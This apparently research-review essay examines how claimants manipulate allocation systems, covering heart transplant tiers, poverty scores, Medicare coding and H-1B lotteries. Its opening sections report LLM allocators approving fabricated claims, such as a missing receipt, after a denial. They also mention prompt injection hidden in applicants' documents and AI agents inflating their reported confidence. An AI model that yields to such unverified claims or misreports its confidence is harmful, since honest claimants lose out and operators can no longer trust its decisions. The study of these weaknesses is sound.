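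The timing of the false claim also mattered. In one case, a customer with no proof of ownership on file asked for compensation for a broken mixer and plates. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the request, then approved it after the customer replied that a receipt was attached, although nothing was. When the original request included the same sentence, the model denied it. The table shows how often each model approved a request because of the same made-up fact, among requests it had denied when they came with a neutral note. In the last column, the model's instructions also warned that everything the customer writes is unverified.

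| Model and reasoning setting | Claim in the request | Claim after a denial | After a denial, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off | 39.2% | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, off | 19.6% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, off | 8.6% | 44.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, on | 3.0% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, off | 36.2% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
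| Seed-2.0-Mini, on | 46.7% | 95.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, on | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

Yao and colleagues suspected that a model treats a later message as newer than the company's records, so they added a line stating that staff had rechecked the records and found no change. With this line, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 7.1% of the requests that followed a denial, down from 85.4%, but Seed with reasoning still approved 74.8%.

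Even with the warning in its instructions, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 45.3% of the false claims when the reviewer's previous message had promised to consider further information. The warning also hurt some honest customers. When the fact sheet confirmed the missing item, Haiku without reasoning approved 86.2% of requests without the warning and 76.7% with it.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model in the test, approved none of the false claims in any version. Yao and colleagues had used it to help select the test cases and ran it only once on each, so its true error rate after a denial could be as high as 2.7%. An operator can apparently make an allocator much more resistant by paying for a better model. These fabrications need no money or skill, so they mainly benefit people who are willing to lie, and resources matter only for finding out which lie works on which model.

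In this test, approving one request takes nothing from another. In Lukk's benchmark, claimants compete for a fixed sum, but nobody checks their stories against a record. A test with both a fixed sum and record checks would show how much honest claimants lose to liars, which neither study measures.

Other features of a conversation may also help persistent claimants. In a social-judgement task in *BayesBench* (2026), models that talked with a user leaned further towards that user's side than models that only read the same evidence. Larger models leaned less as evidence accumulated, but the bias did not disappear. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) shows that a model is more likely to approve a borderline request if the records of three similar cases are marked "approve" instead of "deny". If a system stores its own decisions as precedents, one successful lie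 could therefore help the next succeed. Claimants can also hide instructions to the model inside their documents, a tactic that *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) studies among job applicants.

### Free judgement or a fixed rule

An operator can instead limit the model to reading claims and leave the decision to a fixed rule. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes such a system for medical bills. Ordinary code checks whether a bill exceeds the maximum count for an item or combines items that exclude each other. For each remaining item, the model judges only whether the documentation supports it under the applicable rule. If the model gives no usable answer, the system records the basis for a decision as incomplete instead of guessing.

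In one medical test, fixed rules also applied written criteria more reliably than language models did. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compared language models with ordinary code on choosing which scenario in a clinical guideline fits a patient. The code matched the reference answer in 79.9% of cases, and the best-prompted model in 59.5%.

A model that judges freely can respond to anything in a claim, including the cause of the need, the time of a message and the name of an invented supervisor, whereas a fixed rule responds only to its inputs. Those inputs still need protection, and Yao and colleagues recommend adding a receipt to the fact sheet only after a system has confirmed it. A fixed rule also ignores any need its designer didn't list. Cookson and colleagues see the ability to take such context into account as the main attraction of language models.

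The two designs differ most in what one can prove about them. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), students describe in their own words which courses they want. A model uses the description to answer questions such as which of two timetables the student would prefer, and a fixed pseudo-market assigns the places. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) similarly uses models to turn conversations into bids for packages of goods.

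Suppose the fixed rule $x$ is strategy-proof, and let $m(w)$ be the values that the model extracts from a user's text $w$. The definition of strategy-proofness then gives

$$u_i\big(x(m(w),b_{-i})\big)\;\le\;u_i\big(x(t_i,b_{-i})\big)\quad\text{for every text } w.$$

A user can gain by rewording their honest description only if the model misinterpreted it, and the most they can gain is what they lost through that error.

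In the two-slot example with VCG payments, R's true values for the day and night slots are (6, 4) and S's are (7, 3). If the model estimates R's values as (8, 3) from an honest description, R gets the day slot and pays 4, for a net benefit of 2. If R rewrites the description until the model estimates (6, 4), R gets the night slot for free, for a net benefit of 4. S's net benefit also rises, from 3 to 5. The remaining advantage goes to people who write clearly or can test their text on the model.

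The proof assumes that one user's text does not affect how the model reads anyone else's. Reading all the claims in one prompt could violate this assumption, so the model should read each claim separately. The proof also has every limitation of the rule it relies on, including vulnerability to false names and the advantage wealthier users have when users pay.

Nobody has shown that a language model that judges freely is strategy-proof, meaning that no possible text would let a user gain by lying. Testing can find lies that work but can't show that none exist. Readable rules are easier to check, even when a language model wrote them. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) used a language model to write rules for placing facilities, such as bus stops, based on where people say they live. One rule splits people into a left half and a right half and puts a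 stop at the weighted median of each. It was strategy-proof in the setting for which the model wrote it.

Reading the code revealed a failure elsewhere. Suppose six people live at kilometres 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 of a road, and the three on the left count five times as much as the others. The code places the stops at kilometres 1 and 12, so the person at 10 walks 2 km. If that person claims to live at 11.5, the code counts them in the right half, where their extra weight decides the median. The stop at 12 moves to 11.5, and their walk falls to 1.5 km. An ordinary neural network has no readable code to check for such cases.

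A fixed rule does not prevent misreporting if it rewards inflated inputs. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI agents reported how confident they were in their answers, and the system selected those with the highest confidence. Knowing this, the agents raised their reports by 0.218 on average on the same evidence, and 95.8% of those eligible crossed the cutoff. Also rewarding them for accurate confidence reduced the inflation to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. In a further test where agents could calculate their payoffs, two rules that added compensation to these rewards sharply reduced the distortion.

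Some guarantees extend to free text. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers advisers who write open-ended reports and are paid according to how well their advice turns out. An adviser's report may influence the decision, but it should not influence the answer key that determines their pay. The paper proves that a designer can always build an answer key free of that influence, within a factor of two of the best achievable, by replacing the adviser's report with a random stand-in when producing the key. The critical-value payment for computing jobs follows a similar principle.

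Neither design can recover information that the reports no longer contain. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) proves that when places are limited, the benefit of selecting people by their reports shrinks towards zero as their ability to manipulate those reports becomes more unequal. This holds for every screening rule, including randomised ones. A high score increasingly reflects the applicant's tools, so the allocator has to learn about merit or need in another way, such as through a supervised test or a record that the applicant doesn't control.

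## Field evidence from systems that rank by reported need

In most large rationing systems, the claimant or someone acting for them produces the records used to decide the claim. Hospitals file the forms that place their own patients on the waiting list for a heart transplant, and private insurers report the diagnoses used to calculate their own payments. Many rationing systems are *priority systems*, which serve people in order of a score or category instead of by price.

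A claimant can raise their score by misreporting, as Ben's parents did by giving a false address, or by changing the facts, as they would have done by buying a house next to the school. Researchers who study these systems have had mixed success telling the two apart.

### Hearts ranked by treatment

In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, replaced three tiers of urgency for adult heart patients with six. The tiers rest largely on the treatment a patient is receiving:

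| Tier | Main ways to qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | A machine that does the work of heart and lungs (ECMO), hospital-bound pumps for both sides of the heart, or a life-threatening rhythm |
| 2 | A balloon pump or other temporary pump, or a failing implanted one |
| 3 | High doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, with continuous monitoring |
| 4 | A long-term implanted pump that lets the patient live at home, lower drug doses, or certain rarer heart diseases |
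| 5 | Waiting for a second organ as well |
| 6 | Everyone else |

A balloon pump is a catheter in the aorta that inflates and deflates to help the heart push blood. During consultation in 2016, commenters warned that putting the pump in tier 2 would encourage its use, because it is easier to insert than other devices. *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023) reports that the responsible committee checked the records, found that patients with balloon pumps died on the waiting list about as often as others who would be placed in tier 2, and kept the pump there with stricter conditions. But those records came from a time when a balloon pump gave a patient no higher priority than high-dose drugs did.

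If doctors had gone on treating patients as before, about 6% of new candidates would have started in the top two tiers. Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, took 4,472 candidates from before the change, worked out where the new rule would have put each of them, and compared them with 4,498 candidates from the matching months afterwards. They expected 7.0% in the top two tiers and found 25.5%. The study also forms a chapter of a dissertation, and there Parker (2021), in *Transplant Center Practices and the Survival Benefit of Organ Transplantation*, gives the breakdown:

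| Route into tiers 1 and 2 | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump | 99 | 462 |
| ECMO | 75 | 112 |
| Other pumps and device failures | 139 | 164 |
| Exception request | 0 | 406 |
| Total | 313 | 1,144 |

In an exception request, a hospital argues that a patient who doesn't meet a tier's criteria is as urgent as the patients in that tier. The expected share is zero because the analysis assigned the 91 earlier exception patients to tier 3. Even if all of them had gone into the top two tiers, the expected share would have been only 9%. OPTN had hoped that six tiers would make exceptions rarer.

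The shift lasted throughout the follow-up period, with the odds of a top-two listing about 5 times the earlier odds in the first half and about 8 times in the second.

### Which centres and patients moved up

Ran and colleagues found that 91 of 96 transplant centres listed significantly more patients in the top tiers than expected, after adjusting for differences between patients. The excess ranged from 4.8 to 50.4 percentage points. Parker found that neither a centre's size nor its number of local rivals had a significant effect on how strongly it responded. The odds of a high listing rose almost tenfold in areas where top-tier patients had been getting hearts at the highest rate before 2018, compared with five- to sixfold in the areas with the lowest rates. Parker suggests that centres in the high-rate areas changed their practice to keep transplanting at their old pace.

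The patients most clearly disadvantaged were those living at home with a long-term implanted pump, who are now in tier 4 unless they have a complication. A proposal from OPTN (2025) would give some of them higher priority again, starting with tier 3 after six years on the pump and tier 2 after eight.

*Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) studied 19,213 candidates and found that Black patients had 62% lower odds of an exception listing than comparable white patients before the change, and 28% higher odds afterwards. So the most discretionary part of the system, which one would expect to favor the best-connected, became more accessible to a group that had been much less likely to use it.

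Insurance may matter too. In Parker's model, patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, had about 24% lower odds of a top-two listing than privately insured patients with the same measured illness. That estimate pools the years before and after 2018, so it can't show whether the new rule widened the gap.

An early research letter by Jessica Golbus and colleagues reported that doctors were using some types of pump up to five times as often, with notably greater use among men. In the University of Michigan's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?*, she said this might reflect gaming and could worsen disparities between men and women. Later analyses give the worry about disparities less support. Golbus and colleagues found no significant difference by sex in who got exceptions, and Parker found none in who reached the top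 two tiers. These results don't rule out a difference in the use of particular devices.

### Treatment, exaggeration or advocacy

A doctor who reports a patient's balloon pump is reporting a fact that an inspector could verify. But if the doctor would have used drugs under the old rule, the pump is weaker evidence of how sick the patient is. OPTN's own ethics committee warned in 2018 that doctors could raise a patient's priority this way "even in the absence of true medical necessity".

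Patients' recorded condition worsened far too little to explain a threefold rise in urgent listings. Their hearts pumped slightly less blood on average, and the share with severe impairment rose by about three percentage points. Hospitals that don't do transplants offer a better test, since the rule gave them nothing to gain. Anubodh Varshney and colleagues compared intensive-care patients whose failing hearts had sent them into shock, in a study summarised by Physician's Weekly. At transplant centres, the adjusted odds of a patient having a temporary pump roughly doubled in the year after the change. In the other units, the share of patients with a pump stayed at about 24%. The comparison group is small (53 admissions before and 83 after), and the confidence interval around the doubling runs from 1.1 to 4.2, but this is about as close as the heart data come to isolating the effect of the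 rule.

Some of the pumps replaced drugs. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reports that listings on low-dose heart drugs fell by 18 percentage points in the first five months. The pump also became a worse signal. Carmack reports that once the rule was in force, patients with balloon pumps died on the waiting list at rates closer to those of tier 3 patients than to those of other tier 2 patients. The committee's 2016 check had been sound, but the rule built on it made it out of date. A learned allocator trained on records from before its own deployment would have the same problem. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) makes this point about machine-learned heart policies. It describes the manipulation as rampant and calls it the "device game".

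The rule clearly changed what doctors did, but Parker concedes that registry data can't show whether they knowingly put pumps into patients who didn't need them. "Rampant" therefore overstates the evidence.

Khazanie and Drazner (2019), in *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy*, object to the word "gaming". They describe a patient with low blood pressure and a weak heartbeat for whom some doctors would choose a balloon pump and others drugs. Both choices are defensible, but one of them puts the patient a tier higher. A doctor's first duty is to the patient, and a doctor who reads the rules strictly puts that patient behind those of less scrupulous colleagues. S was in the same position in the two-slot example once R had exaggerated. Khazanie and Drazner acknowledge other motives too. Growing programmes bring prestige and money, and small ones can lose insurance contracts after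 a few unexpected deaths. They also find "patient advocacy" an inadequate label.

The defence explains why good doctors move borderline patients up a tier, but it doesn't help the allocator. If every centre does this, the tier fills and the sickest patients in it lose the priority the rule was meant to give them.

### Exceptions that take effect before anyone reads them

Doctors can exaggerate a written exception request in a way that they can't exaggerate a patient's use of a heart pump. Golbus and colleagues found that the share of heart transplants going to patients listed by exception rose from 10.0% to 32.3%. Review boards approved 95.7% of initial requests.

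The boards also review exception requests late. A patient moves up as soon as the hospital files the request, and Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, measured how many patients receive a heart before the review. The median request took three days to reach the board, and 2,087 of the 8,269 patients with requests received a heart before theirs did. The boards later refused the requests of 115 of these patients. Of the 67 who had received hearts in tier 2 on a refused request, 32 belonged in tier 4 and 19 in tier 6.

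Ahn and colleagues calculate that those 115 patients jumped ahead of 7,381 others. At most 115 of the people passed over missed a transplant at that moment, because each heart could have gone to only one person. Within six weeks, 117 of the 7,381 had died or become too ill to transplant, and nearly a third had received another heart.

The evidence is mixed on whether approved exceptions are exaggerated. In tier 1, Golbus and colleagues found that exception patients were 40% less likely to die or deteriorate on the list than patients who met the standard criteria. The gap disappeared after they adjusted for the patients' clinical details, and exception patients after 2018 had weaker hearts than those before. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* also finds lower death rates among exceptions in tiers 1 and 2, but those rates were still far above the rates in the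 lower tiers, so no other tier would have fitted these patients better. Hospitals probably exaggerate some requests, but Golbus and colleagues couldn't tell which ones without reading the individual narratives.

### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Even so, the 2018 rule seems to have been better than the one it replaced. In Parker's data, 137 of the 4,472 candidates listed under the old rule died within 90 days of listing, compared with 68 of the 4,498 listed under the new one. The share who received a heart within 90 days rose from 34% to 50%.

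Other figures look better but need more caution. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* covers urgent patients who were not on ECMO, and finds that deaths on the list fell from 19% to 7% while the typical wait dropped from 71 days to 19. Survival three years after the transplant was about the same, at 86% and 85%. But if centres move milder cases into the urgent group, its death rate falls even if nobody's chances have improved. Parker's comparison avoids this problem because it counts all new candidates, whatever their tier, but it can't show how people who were already waiting fared. The rule also widened the area over which centres share hearts, so the tiers may not account for all of the improvement.

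Tolmie and Parker (2022) found in *Increased Survival Benefit Amongst Highest Priority Candidates Undergoing Heart Transplant* that patients in the new tier 1 gain more from a transplant than patients in the old top tier did, while patients in tier 2 gain about as much. This fits the rest of the evidence. ECMO, which qualifies patients for tier 1, is dangerous enough that few doctors would use it for the sake of a listing, and tier 1 identifies the sickest patients fairly well. The balloon pump, which qualifies patients for tier 2, is cheap and relatively easy to insert, and tier 2 is no more selective than the crowded old top tier it was meant to thin out.

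OPTN's fix, which its board approved in December 2023, requires hospitals to show that drugs failed before a balloon pump qualifies a patient for tier 2. Of 2,206 tier-2 listings based on balloon pumps, 65% to 83% would not have met this requirement, depending on the records used. The committee applied the same requirement to other temporary pumps inserted through a blood vessel because it expected doctors to switch to them otherwise. The rule took effect in September 2025, nearly seven years after the original change. By then, according to the OPTN/SRTR annual report, tiers 2 and 4 were beginning to resemble the overcrowded tiers of the old system.

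The new condition still depends on what doctors do and when they take measurements. A score based on things doctors can't easily choose would be harder to manipulate. In 2002, liver allocation switched from ranking patients by treatment to a score based largely on test results, and Parker notes that this ended unnecessary stays in intensive care. Ahn and colleagues suggest a similar score for hearts, and reviewing upgrades before they are granted instead of after. Liver boards already review requests in advance, and they now approve fewer of them without any rise in deaths on the waiting list.

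### Poverty scores

Governments that can't observe income often estimate it from a household's possessions, housing and schooling. Colombia began doing so in the 1990s. Local officials interviewed families, a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100, and families with low scores qualified for subsidised health insurance and other benefits. In cities the cutoff for many programmes was 47.

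Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover examined interview records from 1994 to 2003 in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011). At first the scores were smoothly distributed. After the government gave local officials the formula, far more households appeared just below the cutoff than just above it. The gap was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, and some mayors had already been timing interviews around elections.

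The well-resourced user here was the official, who knew the formula and stood to gain votes. A family trying to lower its score honestly, for example by selling a refrigerator, would have needed to know how much the refrigerator counted. So the timing points strongly to false entries. The method can't identify which families' answers were false, because it shows only that too many scores fell on one side of a cutoff.

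A nationwide experiment in Indonesia distinguished between households hiding assets and households buying fewer of them. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the government to add questions about flat-screen televisions and phone SIM cards to the poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions, but television sales hadn't changed. Households were underreporting the televisions they owned, and this faded with time.

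Phone records are harder to falsify, but people can change how they use their phones. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested a defence against this with about 1,500 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what a formula inferred, such as whether they looked like high earners. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to fake. Then they built formulas that took this difficulty into account.

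In their model, a person who gains $w$ points for each extra unit of some behaviour, and gives up $\tfrac12 c x^2$ to change it by $x$, changes it by $w/c$. That raises the score by $w^2/c$. If everyone had the same $c$, all scores would rise equally and the ranking would stay the same, so the harm comes from differences in $c$. With $w=1$, a person with $c=0.5$ gains 2 points and a person with $c=2$ gains half a point, although neither has changed in any way that matters. Halving the weight cuts that gap to a quarter, from 1.5 points to 0.375, while the behaviour still counts half as much as evidence. The formula should therefore favour behaviours that are hard to fake, even if others predict better in data from people who had no reason to fake anything.

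When participants could see the formulas, the ones designed to account for manipulation predicted better than standard ones. Participants responded with real calls and texts, but the payments were small. A single measurement of how hard manipulation is would also soon be out of date if someone started selling software that makes the calls.

### Insurers that report their customers' illnesses

Americans over 65 can get Medicare, the public health insurance program, directly from the government or through a private insurer. The government pays private insurers more for sicker customers, and it judges how sick customers are from the insurers' own records of their diagnoses.

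Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton found in *Upcoding* (2020) that when more people in a county moved from the public programme to private plans, the average recorded risk across both groups rose. The county's residents were no sicker than before, so Geruso and Layton infer that the same person generates a risk score 6% to 16% higher in a private plan, with the highest figures for insurers most closely integrated with the doctors who write the records.

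Not all of the excess is fraud. An insurer can invent an illness, but it can also send a nurse to find a real one that the public programme never recorded, since diagnoses there hardly affect what doctors earn. Both raise the payment equally, and Geruso and Layton's method measures only their sum. Individual records help a little in telling them apart. In 2024 the inspector general of the US health department found $7.5 billion of payments for 2023 that rested on diagnoses from insurers' health assessments and related chart reviews, with no other sign in the data of care for those conditions. Either the diagnosis was wrong or the patient had a serious illness that nobody was treating. In January 2026 affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer that works with its own doctors, agreed to pay $556 million to settle government allegations that they had added unsupported diagnoses to records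 after visits. They did not admit liability.

Medicare's main correction is a flat 5.9% cut to private plans' risk scores. After the cut, an insurer whose scores run 16% too high is still about 9% ahead, while one that codes exactly as the public programme does loses 5.9%. If the average excess is at the low end of Geruso and Layton's range, the cut roughly corrects it, but still penalises insurers that code sincerely, much as a higher pass mark penalises applicants who don't exaggerate.

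The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in 2025 that the government would pay about 20%, or $84 billion, more that year for people in private plans than it would have spent on them directly. It attributed roughly $40 billion of this to diagnosis coding, and the rest mostly to private plans attracting people who cost less than their scores predict. Its estimate for 2026 was lower, at 14% and $76 billion. Over those years the government was applying the same remedy as in Kenya, on a much larger scale, by phasing in a new formula that pays less for some of the diagnoses insurers had recorded most eagerly.

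### What families believe about their chances

There is no record to check a parent's ranking of schools against. Researchers who study the Boston rule and similar rules have to infer families' true preferences, and what they infer depends heavily on what they assume families know.

In 2020, Caterina Calsamiglia, Chao Fu and Maia Güell estimated that switching Barcelona's school admissions from a version of the Boston rule to deferred acceptance would cost the average family the equivalent of €1,020. They used families' applications and assumed that nearly all families knew their real chances at each school. For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (2020), Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed parents in New Haven, Connecticut, about their chances and compared the answers with the actual odds. Many parents were badly wrong and had chosen schools based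 on those beliefs. The researchers found that deferred acceptance would leave families better off on average when they accounted for these mistakes, but worse off when they assumed accurate beliefs.

So the argument that the Boston rule lets families show how much they want a school holds only for families who understand the gamble. In Wake County, North Carolina, the application website showed how many pupils had put each school first. This information was free and open to everyone, and families only had to know that it mattered to use it. Umut Dur, Robert Hammond and Thayer Morrill (2018) could see which families came back to check. Those families tended to avoid the crowded schools, and their children were 9.6 percentage points more likely to get a school they had listed.

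## Field evidence from lotteries, fees and prices

People can't improve their odds in a lottery by exaggerating their need, because entrants don't report it, but they can by entering several times. The clearest record of this is from the H-1B visa, which lets US employers hire foreign professionals. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities, and exempts employers such as universities. Demand exceeds the cap, so each March employers register the people they want to hire, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) draws lots for the fiscal year that starts in October.

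### One ticket per registration, then one per person

Through the draw for fiscal 2024, every registration was a ticket. It cost $10, and several employers could register the same person. WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics* reproduces the agency's counts:

| Fiscal year | Rule | Eligible registrations | For people with more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | One chance per registration | 269,424 | 28,125 (10%) |
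| 2022 | One chance per registration | 301,447 | 90,143 (30%) |
| 2023 | One chance per registration | 474,421 | 165,180 (35%) |
| 2024 | One chance per registration | 758,994 | 408,891 (54%) |
| 2025 | One chance per person | 470,342 | 47,314 (10%) |
| 2026 | One chance per person | 343,981 | 7,828 (2%) |

The 2024 H-1B draw covered about 450,000 different people, according to *Fundamental Changes to H-1B Visas* (2026) by TRAC, a research group that analyses US immigration records. Of these, 350,103 had a single registration. The other 100,000 or so had 408,891 registrations in total, or roughly four each. USCIS selected about a quarter of all registrations, so a person with one had about a 25% chance of winning and a person with four had about 68%.

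When USCIS gave each person one chance in the lottery, however many employers registered them, registrations for people with more than one fell by 88%. The number of different people barely changed, at about 443,000. Some people did have several job offers, but employers with real jobs to fill still had a reason to register them under the new rule, so most of the registrations that disappeared were probably filed only to improve someone's odds.

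Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) explains that USCIS now ties selection to a person's passport. The new rule was effective against false-name manipulation because it is harder to get someone an extra passport than to find another company to register them.

The odds for people who had always entered once rose only from about 25% to about 29%. Duplicates had wasted many of the winning registrations, since a person who won three times could still use only one visa, and USCIS had drawn more registrations for 2024 (188,400) than for 2025 (135,137).

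Before the 2026 draw, USCIS raised the registration fee from $10 to $215. Duplicates fell again, but registrations for people who had only one also fell 21%. The fee probably deterred some speculative entries. Employers' hiring plans were also changing, so only the 2025 drop, which came while registration still cost $10, is a clean measure of the one-person rule's effect.

### Weighting the odds by wage

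For the 2027 draw, held in March 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) stopped giving entrants equal odds. DHS intended its final rule to favour higher-skilled and higher-paid workers while still giving employers a chance at every wage level. Each person now gets one to four tickets, depending on how the offered salary compares with local pay for the same occupation. Level I starts at about the 17th percentile, Level II at the 34th, Level III at the median and Level IV at the 67th.

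A presidential proclamation in September 2025 also affected this draw by requiring employers to pay $100,000 before petitioning for a worker living outside the United States. Most workers already in the country, such as recent graduates of American universities, were exempt.

USCIS received 211,600 registrations, 38.5% fewer than the year before, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. Of the people it selected, 71.5% had advanced degrees from US universities, up from 57%. Only 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level, and by late July the agency had not released shares for the other three levels.

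The fee probably explains most of the fall in registrations. Hiring from abroad had accounted for four in ten new H-1B employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers' H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026). If all registrations for workers abroad had disappeared and nothing else had changed, the pool would have shrunk by 40%, which is close to the actual drop. The immigration lawyers whom Bloomberg Law interviewed also attributed most of the drop to the fee, though they mentioned weaker hiring in the technology industry and companies that did not take part that year.

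The jump in American degrees probably comes from the fee too. *Projected Effects of the New (March 2026) H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, simulates the weighted draw alone, using registrations from earlier years. In that simulation, weighting raises the combined share of people with master's, professional and doctoral degrees by only 0.3 percentage points. The official figure counts only US degrees, so the two measures differ, but weighting could not produce a rise anywhere near 14.5 points. Shutting out people who lived abroad, many of whom had never studied in the United States, would easily produce a rise that large.

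Weighting changed the mix of wage levels among those selected. In the same simulations, people at Level I made up 27% of those selected under equal odds and 14% under the new rule. The official share was higher than that forecast, at 17.7%. A smaller pool would be enough to explain the difference if it had the same mix of wage levels as in 2024 and USCIS drew tickets until 58% of people had won, in line with the rates that law firms described. A winner's remaining tickets leave the draw, so extra tickets matter less as more people win.

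| Wage level | Tickets | Odds DHS projected | Odds in the smaller pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| II | 2 | 31% | 58% |
| III | 3 | 46% | 72% |
| IV | 4 | 61% | 82% |

In this calculation, Level I makes up 17% of the winners, almost exactly the official share. Boundless, a service provider, reports similar odds for its clients, with USCIS selecting 40% of its Level I candidates and 68% of those at Level III.

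Even entry-level candidates may have had better odds than the 30% that DHS estimated for an equal draw, if an employer registered them. The clearest losers were people who never entered the draw because they were abroad and their prospective employers would not pay $100,000, and possibly entry-level candidates whose employers thought a single entry wasn't worth the trouble.

### Three ways to reach a higher wage level

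An employer can raise the wage level it reports for the H-1B lottery without paying the worker more. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *How Strategic Reclassification Can Undercut the New H-1B Lottery Design* (2026) gives the example of a software developer in Washington with an offer of $134,581. That salary is Level II for a software developer and earns two lottery tickets. Level III for a computer systems analyst in the same city starts at $129,480, so the employer could get three tickets by describing the job that way. Nearly 70% of approved software-developer positions already carried a job title that had also been approved for systems analysts.

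Reaching Level III honestly, by raising the salary, would cost the employer about $16,200 a year. Relabelling the job costs almost nothing beyond the advice needed to find the right label, though it carries legal risk.

The study found that 61% of all 2024 registrations could reach a higher level by switching to one of the five most closely related occupations. If every employer who could switch had done so, the average pay of selected workers would have been 5.8% higher than under equal odds, instead of 10% higher. With twenty related occupations to choose from, 81% of registrations could reach a higher level. These are estimates of what is possible, since the simulation doesn't account for inspections or lawyers' caution.

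Employers can also reach a higher wage level by moving the job to a city where the threshold is lower. TRAC points out that a software developer needed a salary of $264,514 to reach Level IV in San Jose, but $156,998 in Dallas and $80,122 in Hattiesburg, Mississippi. A company with offices in several cities can therefore get four lottery tickets for a much lower salary than a company whose only office is in California. The registration is truthful if the person really will work in Dallas.

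The official results show that employers relabeled jobs far less than the simulation allows. Level I has the lowest odds, so its share of the pool must be at least as large as its share of the winners. At least 17.7% of registrations must therefore have claimed only Level I. If employers in the 2024 pool had used every opportunity to relabel jobs among the five nearest occupations, about 6% would have remained at Level I.

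Smaller amounts of inflation could easily go unnoticed in the data. Lawfully, a company that tracks visa cases, estimates in its *H-1B Lottery Analysis* that the pool shifted towards wage Levels III and IV. Real pay rises, a preference for senior staff and jobs labelled at a conveniently high level would all produce this shift. The fee also changed who was in the pool, so these causes can't be separated by comparing the data with earlier years.

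The safeguards work best against employers who change their claims after registering. The occupation, place and wage level in the later petition must match the registration, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. If several employers register the same person, the lowest wage level counts, and USCIS can refuse or revoke a petition if it finds the employer inflated the level, according to Employment Law Worldview. An employer who picks a favourable occupation before registering and sticks to it is much harder to catch, because many jobs fit two descriptions.

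A draw limits how much anyone can gain from inflating a wage level. In 2021, DHS proposed filling the places strictly from the highest wage level down. In the Penn Wharton simulations, that would have left no places for Level I, and moving up a single level could have decided whether someone got a place. Ranking people by their actual pay would have raised average pay by about $54,000, compared with about $10,000 for the weighted draw, but only 2.5% of the places would have gone to Level I. The weighted draw gives up most of that increase to keep some chance for junior workers, much as Li and Qiu's lotteries do.

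### A six-figure fee

A fee doesn't depend on what the employer writes about the job, so relabelling can't reduce it. But it favours employers that can pay. According to Malik's *DHS Proposes new MASSIVE $103,265 Fee for H-1B Visa*, employers had reportedly made only 85 payments of the $100,000 fee before a court struck it down. Bloomberg Law reports that the fee had stopped almost all recruitment from abroad by universities and hospitals, which don't take part in the lottery if they are exempt from the cap.

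Weighting also put small employers at a disadvantage. DHS estimated that the rule would significantly affect 5,193 of 17,069 small employers, or 30%, because they would lose their Level I workers or have to pay more. TRAC notes that the stated target of both policies was large companies that used staffing firms to bring in cheap junior workers.

The fee's legal position is unsettled. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce. On 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 Democratic state attorneys general and struck the fee down as a tax that Congress had never authorised. An appeals court then refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The fee was still in force when employers decided whom to register for the March draw. President Trump renewed the blocked fee in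 September (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*).

In August 2026 the government also proposed a fee of $103,265 on every petition under the cap. It expects the fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year, according to USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026). Unlike the proclamation, the fee would cover petitions for workers already in the country. It could apply from April 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

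In the proposal, DHS justifies the size of the fee by employers' ability to pay. It compares the fee with the median H-1B salary of $133,000, or $798,000 over six years, of which the fee is about 13%. The fee would be about 20% of six years' pay for a worker earning $84,342, the 25th percentile among people selected under equal odds in the Penn Wharton simulation. DHS concedes that some employers, including small ones, may file fewer petitions.

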